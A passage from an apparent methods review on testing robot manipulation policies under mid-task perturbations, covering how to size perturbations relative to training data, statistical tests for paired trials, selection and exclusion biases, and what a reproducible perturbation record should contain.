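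The size of a perturbation also includes how long it lasts. Pakdamansavoji moved a block and put it back 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps later. MoDE's success fell by 4.4 points at delays of 2 and 5 steps, 8.9 points at 10 steps and 15.6 points at 20 steps. FLOWER's success changed by at most 2.2 points at any delay, and X-VLA's results showed no clear trend. These tests had only 42 to 48 cases per policy and delay, and the block sometimes stayed in its new position because the robot was touching it.

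### Why a longer move seemed to do less harm

In the main CALVIN-MAX results, the milder variant of target relocation unexpectedly hurt performance more than the stronger one. Moving the block 6 cm lowered average success by 13.4 points, while moving it 12 cm lowered it by only 10.6.

The stronger change shows a smaller loss than the milder one (10.6 points against 13.4), largely because it often didn't take place. A 12 cm move needs more free space, and the program made the change in only 36% of cases, compared with 66% for the milder variant. Cases where it made no change count as no loss. Dividing each loss by the share of cases where the change was made gives about 13.4 / 0.66 = 20 points for the milder variant and 10.6 / 0.36 = 29 for the stronger one, which reverses the order.

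Even these corrected figures reflect more than the effect of distance. The stronger variant also turns the block by 45°. When the target is a drawer or a slider, both variants move it along its track instead of across the table. The cases with room for a 12 cm move may also differ from the rest, for example by having fewer objects nearby.

X-VLA lost less in the strength tests when the planned block move was larger, and cases where the block didn't move can't fully explain this. It lost 17 points with a planned move of 6 cm before the robot began the instruction, but only 3 points with 12 cm. The 3 points are a net loss of two successes in 60 cases. The block moved in at least 29 of those cases, so the loss among them was at most about 7 points, still well below 17.

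The remaining gap could be due to chance or to the selection of cases with enough room. The longer move may also have put some blocks in positions more common in the training data. CALVIN's demonstrations are public, so anyone could test this last explanation by comparing the new positions with those in the demonstrations.

Other pairs of variants in CALVIN-MAX differ in something other than amount. The stronger sensor noise affects both cameras instead of one, without being more intense, and the average loss rises from 4.9 to 15.2 points. Recoloring the furniture beige reduces performance by 1.3 points and recoloring it slate reduces it by 14.9. For one policy, the difference between the two colors is 60.5 points. Slate isn't a larger change than beige in any obvious unit, so a useful scale for colors would have to compare the new images with the training images.

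LIBERO-MAX has two noise settings. The milder one adds noise with a standard deviation of 24 and blocks out 8% of the image, while the stronger one uses 36 and 16%. X-VLA succeeded in 53.3% of cases under the milder setting and 28.0% under the stronger one. The settings differ in noise, blocked area and the cases tested, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of noise or blocked area alone. If LIBERO-MAX measures noise on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255 and CALVIN-MAX uses a scale from 0 to 1, LIBERO-MAX's noise is about two to three times as strong as CALVIN-MAX's default.

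General severity labels are even less helpful. LIBERO-MAX labels 1,000 of its cases as medium and 7,000 as high. Eight of the fourteen policies lost more points on the medium cases than on the high ones, including X-VLA, which lost 41.1 points on medium and 22.6 on high. The groups contain different kinds of change, so the labels don't form a scale. Grading severity separately for each kind of change, in stated units, would avoid this.

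### Whether distance predicts failure

A measure of unfamiliarity is worth the effort if it predicts failures better than raw units do. ManiUnit allows a rough check of this. Eight of its 21 skills each come from a single household activity, while the other thirteen each come from several. Skills from several activities probably had more varied starting poses in training, so the same offset should be more familiar for them. The averages below come from the published results for each skill.

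| Skills | StarVLA-PI: demonstrated start → joints changed | StarVLA-GR00T: demonstrated start → joints changed |
|---|---|---|
| From one activity | 40% → 9% | 46% → 9% |
| From several activities | 72% → 37% | 74% → 40% |

With changed joints, the policies kept only about a fifth of their success on skills from a single activity and about half on the others. This fits the idea that varied training makes the same offset less unfamiliar. But both groups lost a similar amount in absolute terms, 31 to 36 percentage points. The skills from a single activity were also harder to begin with, and some, such as hanging a picture, need precision. The pattern is only a hint, because the number of activities is a crude measure of how varied the poses were.

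ManiUnit's data would support a much better test. Its segments include the robot's state throughout, and the StarVLA policies learned to move this robot from those segments, because their action modules were randomly initialized. Before running a policy, a researcher could calculate how unfamiliar each altered starting state is for its skill. They could then fit the relation between unfamiliarity and failure on some skills and check its predictions on others. If raw offsets predicted failures just as well, the extra calculation would have no practical benefit.

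The test should also account for physical difficulty. A block near the edge of the robot's reach may be both rare in training and hard to grasp. Failures there would correlate with unfamiliarity even if more training data from that area wouldn't reduce them.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy's internal features separated successful from failed rollouts. A detector like CoRe's can use signs that the arm has already gone wrong, but a measure of perturbation size has to work from the altered state alone, before the policy responds. CoRe's success rates also reflect its whole recovery procedure, so they don't show how closely the distance tracks the risk of failure.

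### When the training data are unknown

Many policies learn first from a large mixture of data and then from a smaller set of demonstrations for a specific robot and its tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that π0.5 was trained on robot, semantic and web data and then adapted to LIBERO. A laboratory may have all of the demonstrations but little or none of the earlier data. A block position missing from the LIBERO demonstrations could still have been common in that earlier data.

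The simplest solution is to measure distance from the available demonstrations and to name them, as in "two standard deviations from the LIBERO demonstrations". Calling them "the training data" may be false. One public set of demonstrations can serve as a common reference for comparing policies. The distance then describes the test but not how familiar each policy is with it.

Successful undisturbed rollouts are another substitute, and a laboratory can collect them for any policy it can run. Like CoRe's reference data, however, they show only where the policy usually goes, which may be just part of what it learned. Rollouts from a narrow set of starting positions would make other states look unfamiliar even if the training data covered them.

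Developers who can't release their data could publish summaries, such as a map of block positions at the start of the task and the covariance of robot and object positions during the reach. They could also calculate how far states sent by other laboratories are from the training data. Either would reveal much less than the recordings. The summaries should account for any artificial variation added during training, such as random cropping or recoloring of images, because the policy learned from the altered images.

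### Testing a range of sizes

If the training data are closed, a laboratory can still test several sizes and publish the whole curve. Doubling the size at each level, as Pakdamansavoji did with noise and camera shifts, covers a wide range with few levels. The range should include a size that hardly affects performance and one that causes most attempts to fail. The null control gives the point at size zero.

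The same cases should appear at every size. If a 12 cm move is impossible in some scenes, leaving those scenes out of the whole curve keeps the comparison fair, and the report should include the number left out. Results for moves toward and away from the center of the training positions should be reported separately, because the two directions can have opposite effects on unfamiliarity and averaging them could hide both effects.

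A curve can also be summarized without relying on one arbitrary strength, such as by the size at which success falls to half its undisturbed rate. For X-VLA in LIBERO-MAX, half the undisturbed rate is 34.1%. Linear interpolation between the tested strengths shows success falling to this level at about 27% of the full camera shift if the shift is present from the start, and at about 44% if it comes mid-task. These estimates are rough because there are only three strengths.

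The horizontal axis should show raw units, so that other laboratories can repeat the test. If the training data are available, the same results can also be plotted on a second graph, with unfamiliarity on the horizontal axis. Suppose policies A and B from the beginning of this section have different curves in centimeters, but the curves coincide when the axis shows standard deviations. The different ranges of their training positions would then be a good explanation for the gap. If the curves still differ, something else is probably involved, such as how the policies process images or how often they receive new ones.

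## How many trials and which comparisons support a claim

A policy that succeeds in 18 of 20 undisturbed attempts and 15 of 20 perturbed ones may be sensitive to the perturbation, or the difference may be due to chance. The number of attempts needed to distinguish these explanations depends on whether the undisturbed and perturbed attempts are paired, which cases the laboratory counts and how many comparisons it makes.

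### Lost and gained successes

In LIBERO-MAX, MolmoAct2 succeeded in 6,427 of 8,000 undisturbed cases. After the change, it failed in 1,336 of those cases and succeeded in 264 that it had failed undisturbed. Its net loss across all cases was (1,336 − 264) / 8,000, or 13.4 points. Its conditional regression, which counts only the losses as a share of undisturbed successes, was 1,336 / 6,427, or 20.8%. The net share of successes lost, which also subtracts the gains, was (1,336 − 264) / 6,427, or 16.7%.

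The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. The table uses the counts that Zhang and colleagues published for five of their fourteen policies.

| Policy | Undisturbed success | Lost | Gained | Net loss (points) | Conditional regression | Net share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 26.1% | 1,170 | 287 | 11.0 | 56.1% | 42.3% |
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3% | 1,336 | 264 | 13.4 | 20.8% | 16.7% |
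| Fast-WAM | 42.0% | 1,672 | 234 | 18.0 | 49.8% | 42.8% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 77.4% | 1,601 | 148 | 18.2 | 25.8% | 23.5% |
| DiT4DiT | 65.1% | 2,205 | 147 | 25.7 | 42.3% | 39.5% |

Of the fourteen policies, SmolVLA ranks best by net loss but worst by conditional regression. Fast-WAM is narrowly the worst by the net share of successes lost. Its net loss is almost the same as Cosmos-Policy's, but Fast-WAM lost half of its successes and Cosmos-Policy lost a quarter.

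Conditional regression can also mislead, because it ignores gains. Suppose a policy succeeds in a random 80% of attempts, whatever the scene, and a change has no effect on it. Of the cases it solves undisturbed, 20% will still fail in the second run, so its conditional regression is 20%. Comparing gains with losses reveals the problem, since the two would be about equal in number here. For MolmoAct2, losses outnumber gains five to one, so chance explains only a small part of its 20.8% conditional regression.

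McNemar's test checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than expected from chance. It excludes pairs in which both runs ended the same way, which leaves out 6,400 pairs for MolmoAct2. If the change made no difference on average, each of the other 1,600 pairs would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. We would then expect about 800 losses, with a standard deviation of √1,600 / 2 = 20. The 1,336 losses observed are almost 27 standard deviations above 800.

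The exact probability is easy to calculate when there are few such pairs. If *k* pairs change outcome and all are losses, the two-sided *p*-value is 2 × (1/2)*ᵏ*. This is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six, so a result needs at least six such pairs to be significant at the usual 5% level. When Pakdamansavoji replaced the instruction partway through a task, Seer-Large had five losses and no gains. A 95% interval from resampling the cases excluded zero, but McNemar's test was not significant. With only five pairs changing outcome, the exact test is safer to rely on.

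Pairing also saves runs. If the cases are independent, the standard error of MolmoAct2's net loss is 0.48 points. With two unpaired groups of 8,000 runs and the same success rates, the standard error would be 0.69 points, and matching the paired result would take about twice as many runs.

### When the planned change never happens

In CALVIN-MAX, the instruction chain failed before the affected instruction in about 20% of the main cases, and the trigger rule never fired in another 6% to 8%. For physical changes, the program also found no valid change in 15.8% of cases and rejected another 4.5% after its checks.

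These cases stay in the average and count as no loss, so for any one policy:

loss over all cases = share of cases realized × loss in realized cases.

Averaging over all planned cases, including those where the perturbation never happened, can make a damaging event look harmless. A block can slip from the gripper only if the robot is holding one, which was true in 37% of the planned cases. Across the ten policies, the slip lowered success by 1.6 points over all planned cases and by 4.9 points over those where it happened. A push on the arm, which happened in 74% of cases, lowered success by 4.2 points over all planned cases and by 5.6 points over those where it happened.

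Including cases in which the change never took place can reverse a comparison between policies. Over all cases, X-VLA lost 8.6 points and 3D Diffuser Actor lost 6.1. The change took place in 74.7% of X-VLA's cases but only 44.6% of 3D Diffuser Actor's. Dividing each policy's loss by its share gives losses of about 11.5 points for X-VLA and 13.7 for 3D Diffuser Actor.

The corrected figures don't show which policy is more robust either. 3D Diffuser Actor often failed earlier in the chain, so its realized cases are only the ones it reached. These are probably easier than average, and they differ from X-VLA's.

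Within one policy, the realized cases allow a fair comparison, because the undisturbed run and the validity checks determine which cases count before anyone sees the effect of the change. Excluding cases because of what happened afterwards would bias the comparison. For example, X-VLA sometimes completes an instruction before it receives an image of the change. Dropping these runs for that reason would remove successes and exaggerate the loss.

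LIBERO-MAX also includes cases in which no change occurred in its average, but it has fewer of them. The trigger fired in 87.7% of SmolVLA's cases and 96.6% of MolmoAct2's. If both runs in each untriggered pair had the same outcome, the loss in triggered cases alone would be about 12.6 points for SmolVLA and 13.9 for MolmoAct2, compared with 11.0 and 13.4 across all cases.

A report should give both averages and the number of cases that dropped out for each reason. To compare policies, it could also give the losses on cases where the change took place for every policy. These cases would probably be few and fairly easy, but they would be the same planned cases for each policy.

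### Cases that are not independent

In CALVIN-MAX, each policy ran 1,526 held-out cases from 385 chains, so on average about four cases share one undisturbed run. If that run goes badly early, all four may be affected. With *m* cases per chain and a correlation *ρ* between their results, *n* cases contain roughly as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 1,526 cases are equivalent to 1,526 / 1.6, or about 950, independent cases.

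Pakdamansavoji allows for this by resampling whole chains. The program draws 385 chains at random with replacement and recalculates the result from all their cases. It repeats this 5,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. McNemar's test assumes every case is independent, so it can overstate the evidence when cases share a run.

LIBERO-MAX has a similar problem because its 1,000 camera cases reuse the same 40 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues resampled whole tasks, the advantage of a mid-task camera shift over an early one remained.

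Measuring how much a result depends on the training run requires testing several trained versions of a policy, not just more cases. Pakdamansavoji tested the three released versions of MoDE, which were trained with different random seeds, on the same 486 cases. The timing effect was +9.4, +6.8 and +6.2 points for perceptual changes, and +0.9, −0.9 and −5.7 points for physical changes. The intervals are wide enough that sampling noise could explain these differences, so we can't tell from these three versions how much the training run matters. The main results of both benchmarks use one trained version of each policy, so they support claims about those versions more strongly than claims about the methods that produced them.

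### Many comparisons and little power

Fourteen policies and eight kinds of change give 112 combinations. If no change had any effect, testing each combination at the 5% level would produce five or six false alarms on average. The Holm correction reduces false alarms by making the thresholds stricter. With ten tests, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05 / 10, the next below 0.05 / 9, and so on until one misses its threshold.

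In CALVIN-MAX, the gap in timing effects between perceptual and physical changes had a 95% interval above zero for seven of the ten policies. Only four remained significant after the Holm correction. MoDE narrowly missed significance, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.052.

If a test has little power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect, a result that misses the threshold is weak evidence of no effect. Pakdamansavoji put the power for a single policy at about 0.25 for a gap of 5 points and 0.8 for a gap of 9 points. Experiments that detected a true gap of 5 points would tend to overestimate it, because only an unusually large estimate would pass the threshold.

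Both power figures are consistent with a standard error of about 2.6 points and the strictest Holm threshold, 0.005. With the same standard error, testing only one policy at the 5% level would have a power of about 0.6 to detect a 5-point gap, so testing ten policies at once accounts for much of the difficulty.

The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected. Detecting a 5-point difference as reliably as a 9-point one takes (9 / 5)² = 3.24 times as many cases, or about 4,900 per policy. The parts of CALVIN-MAX that supplied the held-out cases contain 5,130 cases, so running them all would be roughly enough. Pooling the ten policies needs fewer cases per policy and gave a clear result, but that result applies only to the policies as a group.

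### Hypotheses fixed in advance

The pooled gap fell from 9.3 points on the exploratory cases to 6.0 on the held-out ones. It shrank for nine of the ten policies and stayed the same for GR-1. A drop like this is expected when researchers form a hypothesis and test it on the same data. They pursue the gaps that look largest, and some of those look large by chance, so they tend to shrink on new cases.

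Planning a test around the inflated estimate would also result in too few trials. A test designed to detect a 9-point gap in one policy with a power of 0.8 would have a power of just under 0.4 if the true gap were 6 points.

Pakdamansavoji's plan, fixed on 4 November 2026, left some choices open, including whether the Holm correction it required for tests on individual policies also applied to the check that a rewound run matched an early-change run. Three policies passed this check without the correction, but only X-VLA passed with it. A script that settled the question dates from three days after the plan, when interim results for eight policies were available. Pakdamansavoji reports both readings.

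Under another rule in the plan, an estimated timing effect for physical changes would count as "no detectable" effect if it was within 1 point of zero. The held-out estimate of −0.6 points met the rule, but adding the exploratory cases gave −1.01, which didn't. Such a small difference shouldn't change the conclusion. A better rule would require the whole interval to lie within a range too small to matter. The held-out interval reached −2.2, so it would not have met a limit of 1 point.

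### What twenty physical trials can show

Physical studies often run 20 trials per condition, which leaves a wide range of plausible success rates. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% interval of 70% to 97% for 18 successes in 20, and 15% to 52% for 6 in 20. Those two results clearly differ, with a *p*-value of about 0.0002 from Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate groups.

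Smaller differences are hard to detect. The table shows the chance of detecting a drop from a true success rate of 90% with Fisher's test at the 5% level.

| True success rate with the perturbation | Chance of detection with 20 trials per condition | Trials per condition for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | About 220 |
| 70% | 24% | About 70 |
| 50% | 74% | About 25 |

RoboDojo's physical trials take about 67 seconds each. At that pace, detecting the 10-point drop would take about eight hours for one policy and one perturbation.

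In the cup-pushing experiment by Qian and colleagues, displacing the objects reduced the three policies' successes by 3, 7 and 8 out of 20. Fisher's test gives *p*-values of 0.41, 0.048 and 0.026. After a Holm correction for three tests, none of the differences is significant, although all three are in the same direction.

Showing that one policy is more robust than the other requires a direct comparison of their losses, which the first and last *p*-values don't provide. The losses were 15 and 40 points, a difference of 25 points with an approximate 95% interval from −12 to +62. A comparison of two losses combines the noise of four success rates, so it needs more trials than showing that a perturbation hurts one policy.

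Experimenters can also pair physical trials by running the same starting scene with and without the perturbation. The robot's movements will differ from the first action onward, however, so this probably saves fewer trials than replaying actions in a simulator.

### Stopping early

Because physical trials are slow, a laboratory may want to check the results as they come in and stop once the gap looks convincing. With an ordinary test, this makes false positives more likely, because each check is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result. Five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%.

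Sequential tests allow a laboratory to check after every trial. One type works like a series of bets. The laboratory starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Before each pair of trials, it bets a fraction *λ* of the stake that the undisturbed run will do better than the perturbed one. If the two runs score *r*₀ and *r*₁, both between 0 and 1, the stake is multiplied by

1 + *λ*(*r*₀ − *r*₁).

If the perturbation does no harm, the bets do not make the stake grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20, however often the laboratory checks it. The laboratory can therefore stop at 20 and report harm with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

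With *λ* = 0.5, each lost success multiplies the stake by 1.5, each gained success halves it, and a pair with equal outcomes leaves it unchanged. Eight losses without a gain bring the stake to 1.5⁸ = 25.6, which is enough to stop. With one gain, it takes ten losses. A one-sided McNemar test with a fixed number of trials would need only five losses without a gain, so being able to stop at any time requires more losses. The laboratory can reduce the extra number needed by adjusting *λ* as results come in, provided that it chooses each value before seeing the next result.

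The scores don't have to be 0 or 1. A robot that picks up the block but drops it outside the bin could score 0.5, and this extra information can lead to a decision sooner.

The laboratory should still set a maximum number of trials. If the stake hasn't reached 20 by then, the result is undecided and doesn't show that the perturbation is harmless. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the loss, because a run of bad luck under the perturbation makes an early stop more likely. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this.

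### Choosing cases the policy has already solved

A laboratory may want to perturb only the cases that a policy solves undisturbed, because only those cases have a success to lose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. The model chose each target position for the robot's arms in RoboDojo's simulator, without fine-tuning for the task.

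The team tested six perturbations on a task where the robot picks up a named object. The model made one attempt per condition on eight layouts, all of which it had solved without perturbations.

| Condition | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 8 |
| Images upside down | 8 |
| Images mirrored | 6 |
| Head camera hidden | 6 |
| Coordinate axes reversed | 4 |
| Only the right wrist camera visible | 3 |
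| Random offset, averaging 10 cm, on every movement | 3 |

All six perturbations were active from the model's first turn, so they are closer to static shifts than to mid-task changes. However, the random offset recurs with every movement.

The undisturbed score of 8 out of 8 results from how the layouts were selected. On the full set of 50 layouts, the model succeeded in 42, or 84%. If its failures there were mostly bad luck, a second undisturbed attempt at the eight chosen layouts would produce 6.7 successes on average, and 6 or fewer about 37% of the time. The two scores of 6 are therefore no evidence that mirrored images or a hidden head camera hurt performance. The scores of 3 are too low to explain this way. If the model instead failed because particular layouts were hard, the selection would matter less, but a single attempt per layout can't distinguish bad luck from hard layouts.

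McNemar's test doesn't help either, because the selection removed every case in which the model could have gained a success. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the selection guaranteed a perfect baseline and that the sample is too small to rank the conditions. Rerunning the same eight layouts without disturbance, or choosing layouts without looking at the results, would have given a fairer baseline.

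Another experiment in the same study, which included failures, compared the model's attempts at 340 layouts from 34 tasks with and without an example solution in the prompt. With an example that included images, 48 successes became failures and 31 failures became successes, a net loss of 5.0 percentage points. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.07, so this difference could be chance. With an example in words, 52 successes became failures and 18 failures became successes, for which the *p*-value is below 0.001. Both tests treat the layouts as independent, although outcomes for layouts from the same task may be related.

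The team then split the tasks by whether the model had ever solved them without an example. With the image example, successes rose from 0 to 2 out of 150 on the tasks it had never solved and fell from 78 to 59 out of 190 on the others. Part of this difference would appear even if the examples had no effect, because successes in the first group could only rise, and the second group included every lucky success from the original attempts.

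## What papers report and what a full record needs

With enough trials, a laboratory can show that moving a block lowers a policy's success rate, but others can check that result only if they know how far the block moved, when it moved and which trials the laboratory left out.

The table compares what eight papers from 2025 and 2026 report about their perturbations. The papers are examples rather than a systematic survey, so the table doesn't show how common each reporting practice is. Two papers have separate rows for their simulated and physical tests.

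| Study | Applied by | Trigger | Size | Trials | Same change for every policy? | If the change can't go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-MAX, simulated | Program | Gripper within 18 cm of the object | Two fixed variants of each kind | 8,000 pairs per policy | Yes, but the gripper's path differs | Case stays in the average |
| CALVIN-MAX, simulated | Program | Six rules, mainly gripper within 6 cm | Two variants, such as 6 and 12 cm | 1,526 cases per policy | Same specification, adapted to the scene | Case counts as no loss; separate figures for realized cases |
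| LIBERO-Pro2.0, simulated | Program | Set case by case | Set task by task | 335 pairings of task and change | Yes, within a task | No count for each policy |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, simulated | Program | 30%, 55% or 75% of a stage | 12 cm for a moved object | 600 per policy and kind of change | Same rule, timed for each policy | Another episode replaces it |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, physical | Software or an operator | Same fractions of the whole skill | About 7° to 18° per joint before scaling; no distance for moved objects | 20 per condition | One policy, with and without a recovery method | Software redraws unsafe joint movements |
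| Shin and colleagues, simulated | Program | Set time, usually near the grasp | Gripper 4–10 cm; object 1–6 cm or tilted 70–100° | 480 per method | Yes, at the same time step | Not stated |
| Shin and colleagues, physical | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 90 | Not stated | Excluded if the object is out of reach, mostly hidden or unrecoverable; no count |
| Huang and colleagues, physical | Not stated | During the approach, in some tasks | Not stated | 20 per task | Only one system perturbed | Not stated |
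| Qian and colleagues, physical | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 20 per policy | Unclear without a distance | No trigger stated |
| Johnson and colleagues, physical | The team, by hand | After a completed lift | Not stated | One demonstration | One policy | Does not apply |

### Where the descriptions become thin

The papers in this table specify much less about physical tests than about simulated ones. Neither Shin and colleagues nor Zhang, Liu and colleagues say how far objects moved in their physical trials, although both give distances for their simulated ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues do give sizes for the joint movements that their software commanded on the physical robot, so the difference seems to depend on whether a computer applied the change, since a program needs a number for the distance to move a block and a person doesn't.

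Zhang, Liu and colleagues probably could have reported how far the operator moved each object with little extra work, because their system already estimated every object's position. They report that, in recoveries after the operator intervened, an average of 2.77 of the three objects were out of place by more than a set tolerance, such as 3 cm horizontally. The recovery method compared the objects' positions with their target positions, but the same measurements would also show the distances the operator had moved them.

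None of the perturbation sizes in the table is measured relative to the training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that all their physical tests lie outside the training distribution because the demonstrations contained no disturbances. The disturbances themselves do, but an operator may still move an object to a place where it often appeared in the demonstrations.

Training can also include milder versions of the test. In *BRIDGE-WA*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on slightly altered images, robot states and instructions, then tested it with new tablecloths, extra objects and different lighting. A report should describe the alterations used in training, because they may have made the test conditions more familiar to the policy.

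The column on whether every policy faced the same change also needs careful reading, because "the same" can mean different things. Shin and colleagues made each simulated change at the same time step for all methods, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues made changes at the same stage of the task. Both choices are defensible, as long as the report states what stayed the same.

Replacing episodes in which the perturbation couldn't be applied can bias the results. In their simulated tests of physical disturbances, Zhang, Liu and colleagues continued until they had 20 valid episodes for each task and timing. This gives every policy the same number of trials, but it hides how many episodes they discarded. Tests that make the robot drop an object are a particular problem, because the robot has to lift the object first. The paper doesn't explicitly report what happened to runs in which the robot never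 lifted it.

If the team replaced those runs, the test covered only attempts in which the policy had already managed the hardest part. That might help explain why the policy OpenVLA succeeded in 41.3% of episodes after a dropped object but in only about 3% after each of the other three disturbances. The drop may also have been easier to recover from. Publishing the number of discarded episodes for each policy would help distinguish these explanations.

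A report should also state whether the robot received a signal that a perturbation had happened. In the main simulated test by Shin and colleagues, the policy succeeded in 56.3% of episodes without their recovery method, 74.0% when the method was given the time of the perturbation, and 64.4% when it had to detect the problem from the robot's own movements. More than half of the 17.7-point improvement therefore depended on the signal. On one group of tasks, delaying the signal by only 10 time steps lowered success from 73.3% to 65.8%.

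Some perturbations have no single trigger to report. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark of 80 household tasks for a two-armed robot, blurs every camera image and shifts it by up to 5 pixels in a random direction. Bai and colleagues include a simulated test in which the camera's viewpoint changes throughout the task. For these tests, the record should give when the disturbance starts, its range and the rule for updating it, plus the camera's path if the camera moves.

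Released code is much more useful for repeating a simulated test than a physical one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues mention a code release that includes software versions, and Huang and colleagues link to videos of their robot recovering. But code can't reproduce an operator's hand movement, and a video without a scale or a clock gives only a rough idea of it. To repeat that movement, other laboratories need a log of the object's path. When the perturbation is a commanded joint movement, publishing the saved commands would let anyone with the same model of arm repeat it.

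### What existing guidance covers

In their guidelines, Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask researchers to report many of the ordinary parts of a robot test, including the success criteria, the number of trials per condition, the dates and order of the evaluations, and the starting conditions. They also ask how the starting conditions relate to those in training, which is close to what a perturbation test needs.

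Their example of an ambiguous success rule is a robot that had to pour ice from a cup into a sink. It poured the ice, hesitated and then tipped the cup over on the table. Two of the three authors watching called this a failure and one called it a success. They recommend that whoever designs the task write detailed criteria in advance and that someone else evaluate the trials. In a perturbation test, the criteria also have to cover cases in which the perturbation itself completes or undoes the task.

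Giving counts as well as percentages can reveal how a team scored its trials. Huang and colleagues report a success rate of 15% over 50 ordinary trials for one comparison method, which works out to 7.5 successes. They explain in their appendix that a few trials of the comparison methods received half credit because they reached the final stage but ran out of time.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend a checklist of intermediate steps. One of their policies flipped a pancake in all 23 trials but served it in only 4, so its failures came after the flip. For a moved block, the evaluator could record whether the gripper turned toward the new position, touched the block, lifted it and placed it in the bin. The evaluator should also record collisions and emergency stops.

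Such details also help researchers choose a perturbation. In a sample report, Kress-Gazit and colleagues compare two policies that had to put an energy bar on a tray. The policies succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. The first usually failed by missing or dropping the bar, while the second picked it up every time but sometimes didn't put it on the tray. Moving the bar would probably be a harder test for the first policy, and moving the tray for the second.

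A computer can check some of these steps automatically. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about measurements over time. One of their examples requires a robot to pick up a spatula within 10 seconds of dropping it. A similar rule for a moved block might be that the gripper has to come within 6 cm of it in the next five seconds. The method also gives a margin:

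margin = 6 cm − smallest distance during those five seconds.

If the gripper's closest distance is 4 cm, the margin is +2 cm and the robot passes, but if it is 9 cm, the margin is −3 cm and the robot fails.

A run in which the block never moves automatically satisfies a rule such as "if the block moves, the gripper must follow." In an example by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot was supposed to keep its gripper above a certain height whenever it touched a bowl, and runs in which it never touched the bowl received the highest scores. A perturbation test should therefore count runs in which the condition never occurs separately before applying such a rule.

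These guidelines focus on the conditions at the start of a trial, which Kress-Gazit and colleagues consider most important for tasks without interaction. They don't cover the trigger for a mid-task change, the measurement of that change, the person who applied it or a control in which that person changes nothing. A laboratory could follow them fully and still leave out most of what is needed to repeat a perturbation.

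### Formal standards

Norton and Flynn point to three documentation standards from the standards organization ASTM International that robotics laboratories could build on:

- F3218-19 covers how to document environmental conditions.
- F3381-19 covers how to describe stationary obstacles.
- F3327-23 covers how to record the configuration of a test.

All three are for driverless ground vehicles, and they standardize the description of a test, not a disturbance during it. The first and third would need only small changes for a robot arm, although Norton and Flynn note that custom hardware needs extra detail. The standard for stationary obstacles would need more work, since a perturbation during a task often involves something that moves.

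The Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition (ARIAC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is closer to a perturbation test. Robots in a simulated factory face "agility challenges" such as a dropped part or a sensor blackout. The competition gives entrants common events, but it isn't a formal standard for manipulation tests in general.

### A minimal record

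The following record is for an invented trial in which a person moves a block while a robot reaches for it. The last column shows which entries a laboratory has to make every time.

| Item | Entry for the invented trial | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Intended change | Block 10 cm to the robot's left in half a second, without turning | Once |
| Delivered change | 9.2 cm to the left in 0.6 seconds; block turned by 7° | Every trial |
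| Trigger and timing error | Tone at a distance of 6.0 cm, 6.3 seconds into the trial; block moved 0.28 seconds later, with the gripper 3.1 cm away | Every trial |
| Operator and blinding | Operator B didn't know which policy was running and guessed wrongly; another person judged success from the video | Every trial |
| Signals to the robot | None; the policy had only its cameras and joint sensors | Once |
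| Distance from training data | Move of 1.5 standard deviations; new position 1.1 from the average of 200 demonstrations; earlier training data unknown | Every trial |
| Controls from the same layout | Success when undisturbed, when a hand touched the block without moving it, and when the block began in its new position | Every layout |
| Outcome | Failure; the gripper turned toward the block but closed beside it | Every trial |
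| Excluded trials | Of 60 planned trials, 5 repeated because the move was too late or outside 8–12 cm; 4 never reached the trigger and stayed in the average | Once |
| Policy settings | Trained version, *H* = 16, *s* = 8, 20 actions per second, computing time, type of action, time limit and safety limits | Once |
| Actions left over | 5 when the block began to move | Every trial |
| Files | Video from two cameras; timed log of joints, actions and block position | Every trial |

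The trigger distance was 6 cm, but the gripper was 3.1 cm from the block when the block began to move. At its average speed since the tone, about 10 cm per second, the gripper would travel another 2.6 cm toward the block's old position during the five leftover actions. The next image would still show the block sliding. A report that gave only the intended change would omit these details.

One such trial is weak evidence about the cause of the failure, even with three successful controls, because a policy can succeed once and fail the next time in the same layout. The evidence comes from the totals over all layouts. The report should also give the median and range of the delivered distance and delay for each policy. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether one policy happened to receive later or longer moves.

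The entry for policy settings includes safety limits because they can end a trial. Zhang, Liu and colleagues capped the gripper's speed, kept the gripper at least 3 mm above the table and aborted any episode with a speed fault. They used the same limits with and without their recovery method, so that comparison was fair. A laboratory with stricter limits might record more failures after the same push.

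A full record also needs the policy's computing time. Shin and colleagues report that an ordinary call to their policy takes 7.47 seconds on average. If a robot stands still for that long, a person could move an object and withdraw before the arm moves again, which would be a different test from moving the same object while the arm is executing its actions.

Norton and Flynn warn that recording too much could discourage researchers, and propose a "sufficiently complete" description instead. In the invented trial, the robot's log and a camera would supply most of the entries that change with each trial. The operator would only have to add the guess about the policy and any unusual events. A laboratory without a tracker could film the table with a ruler and a clock in view, then measure the distance and delay from the video.

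If time is very short, the video and the list of excluded trials are the most important parts to keep. Other researchers can work out many of the missing numbers from a good video, but they can't recover trials that nobody mentioned.

### One fixed test or an open specification

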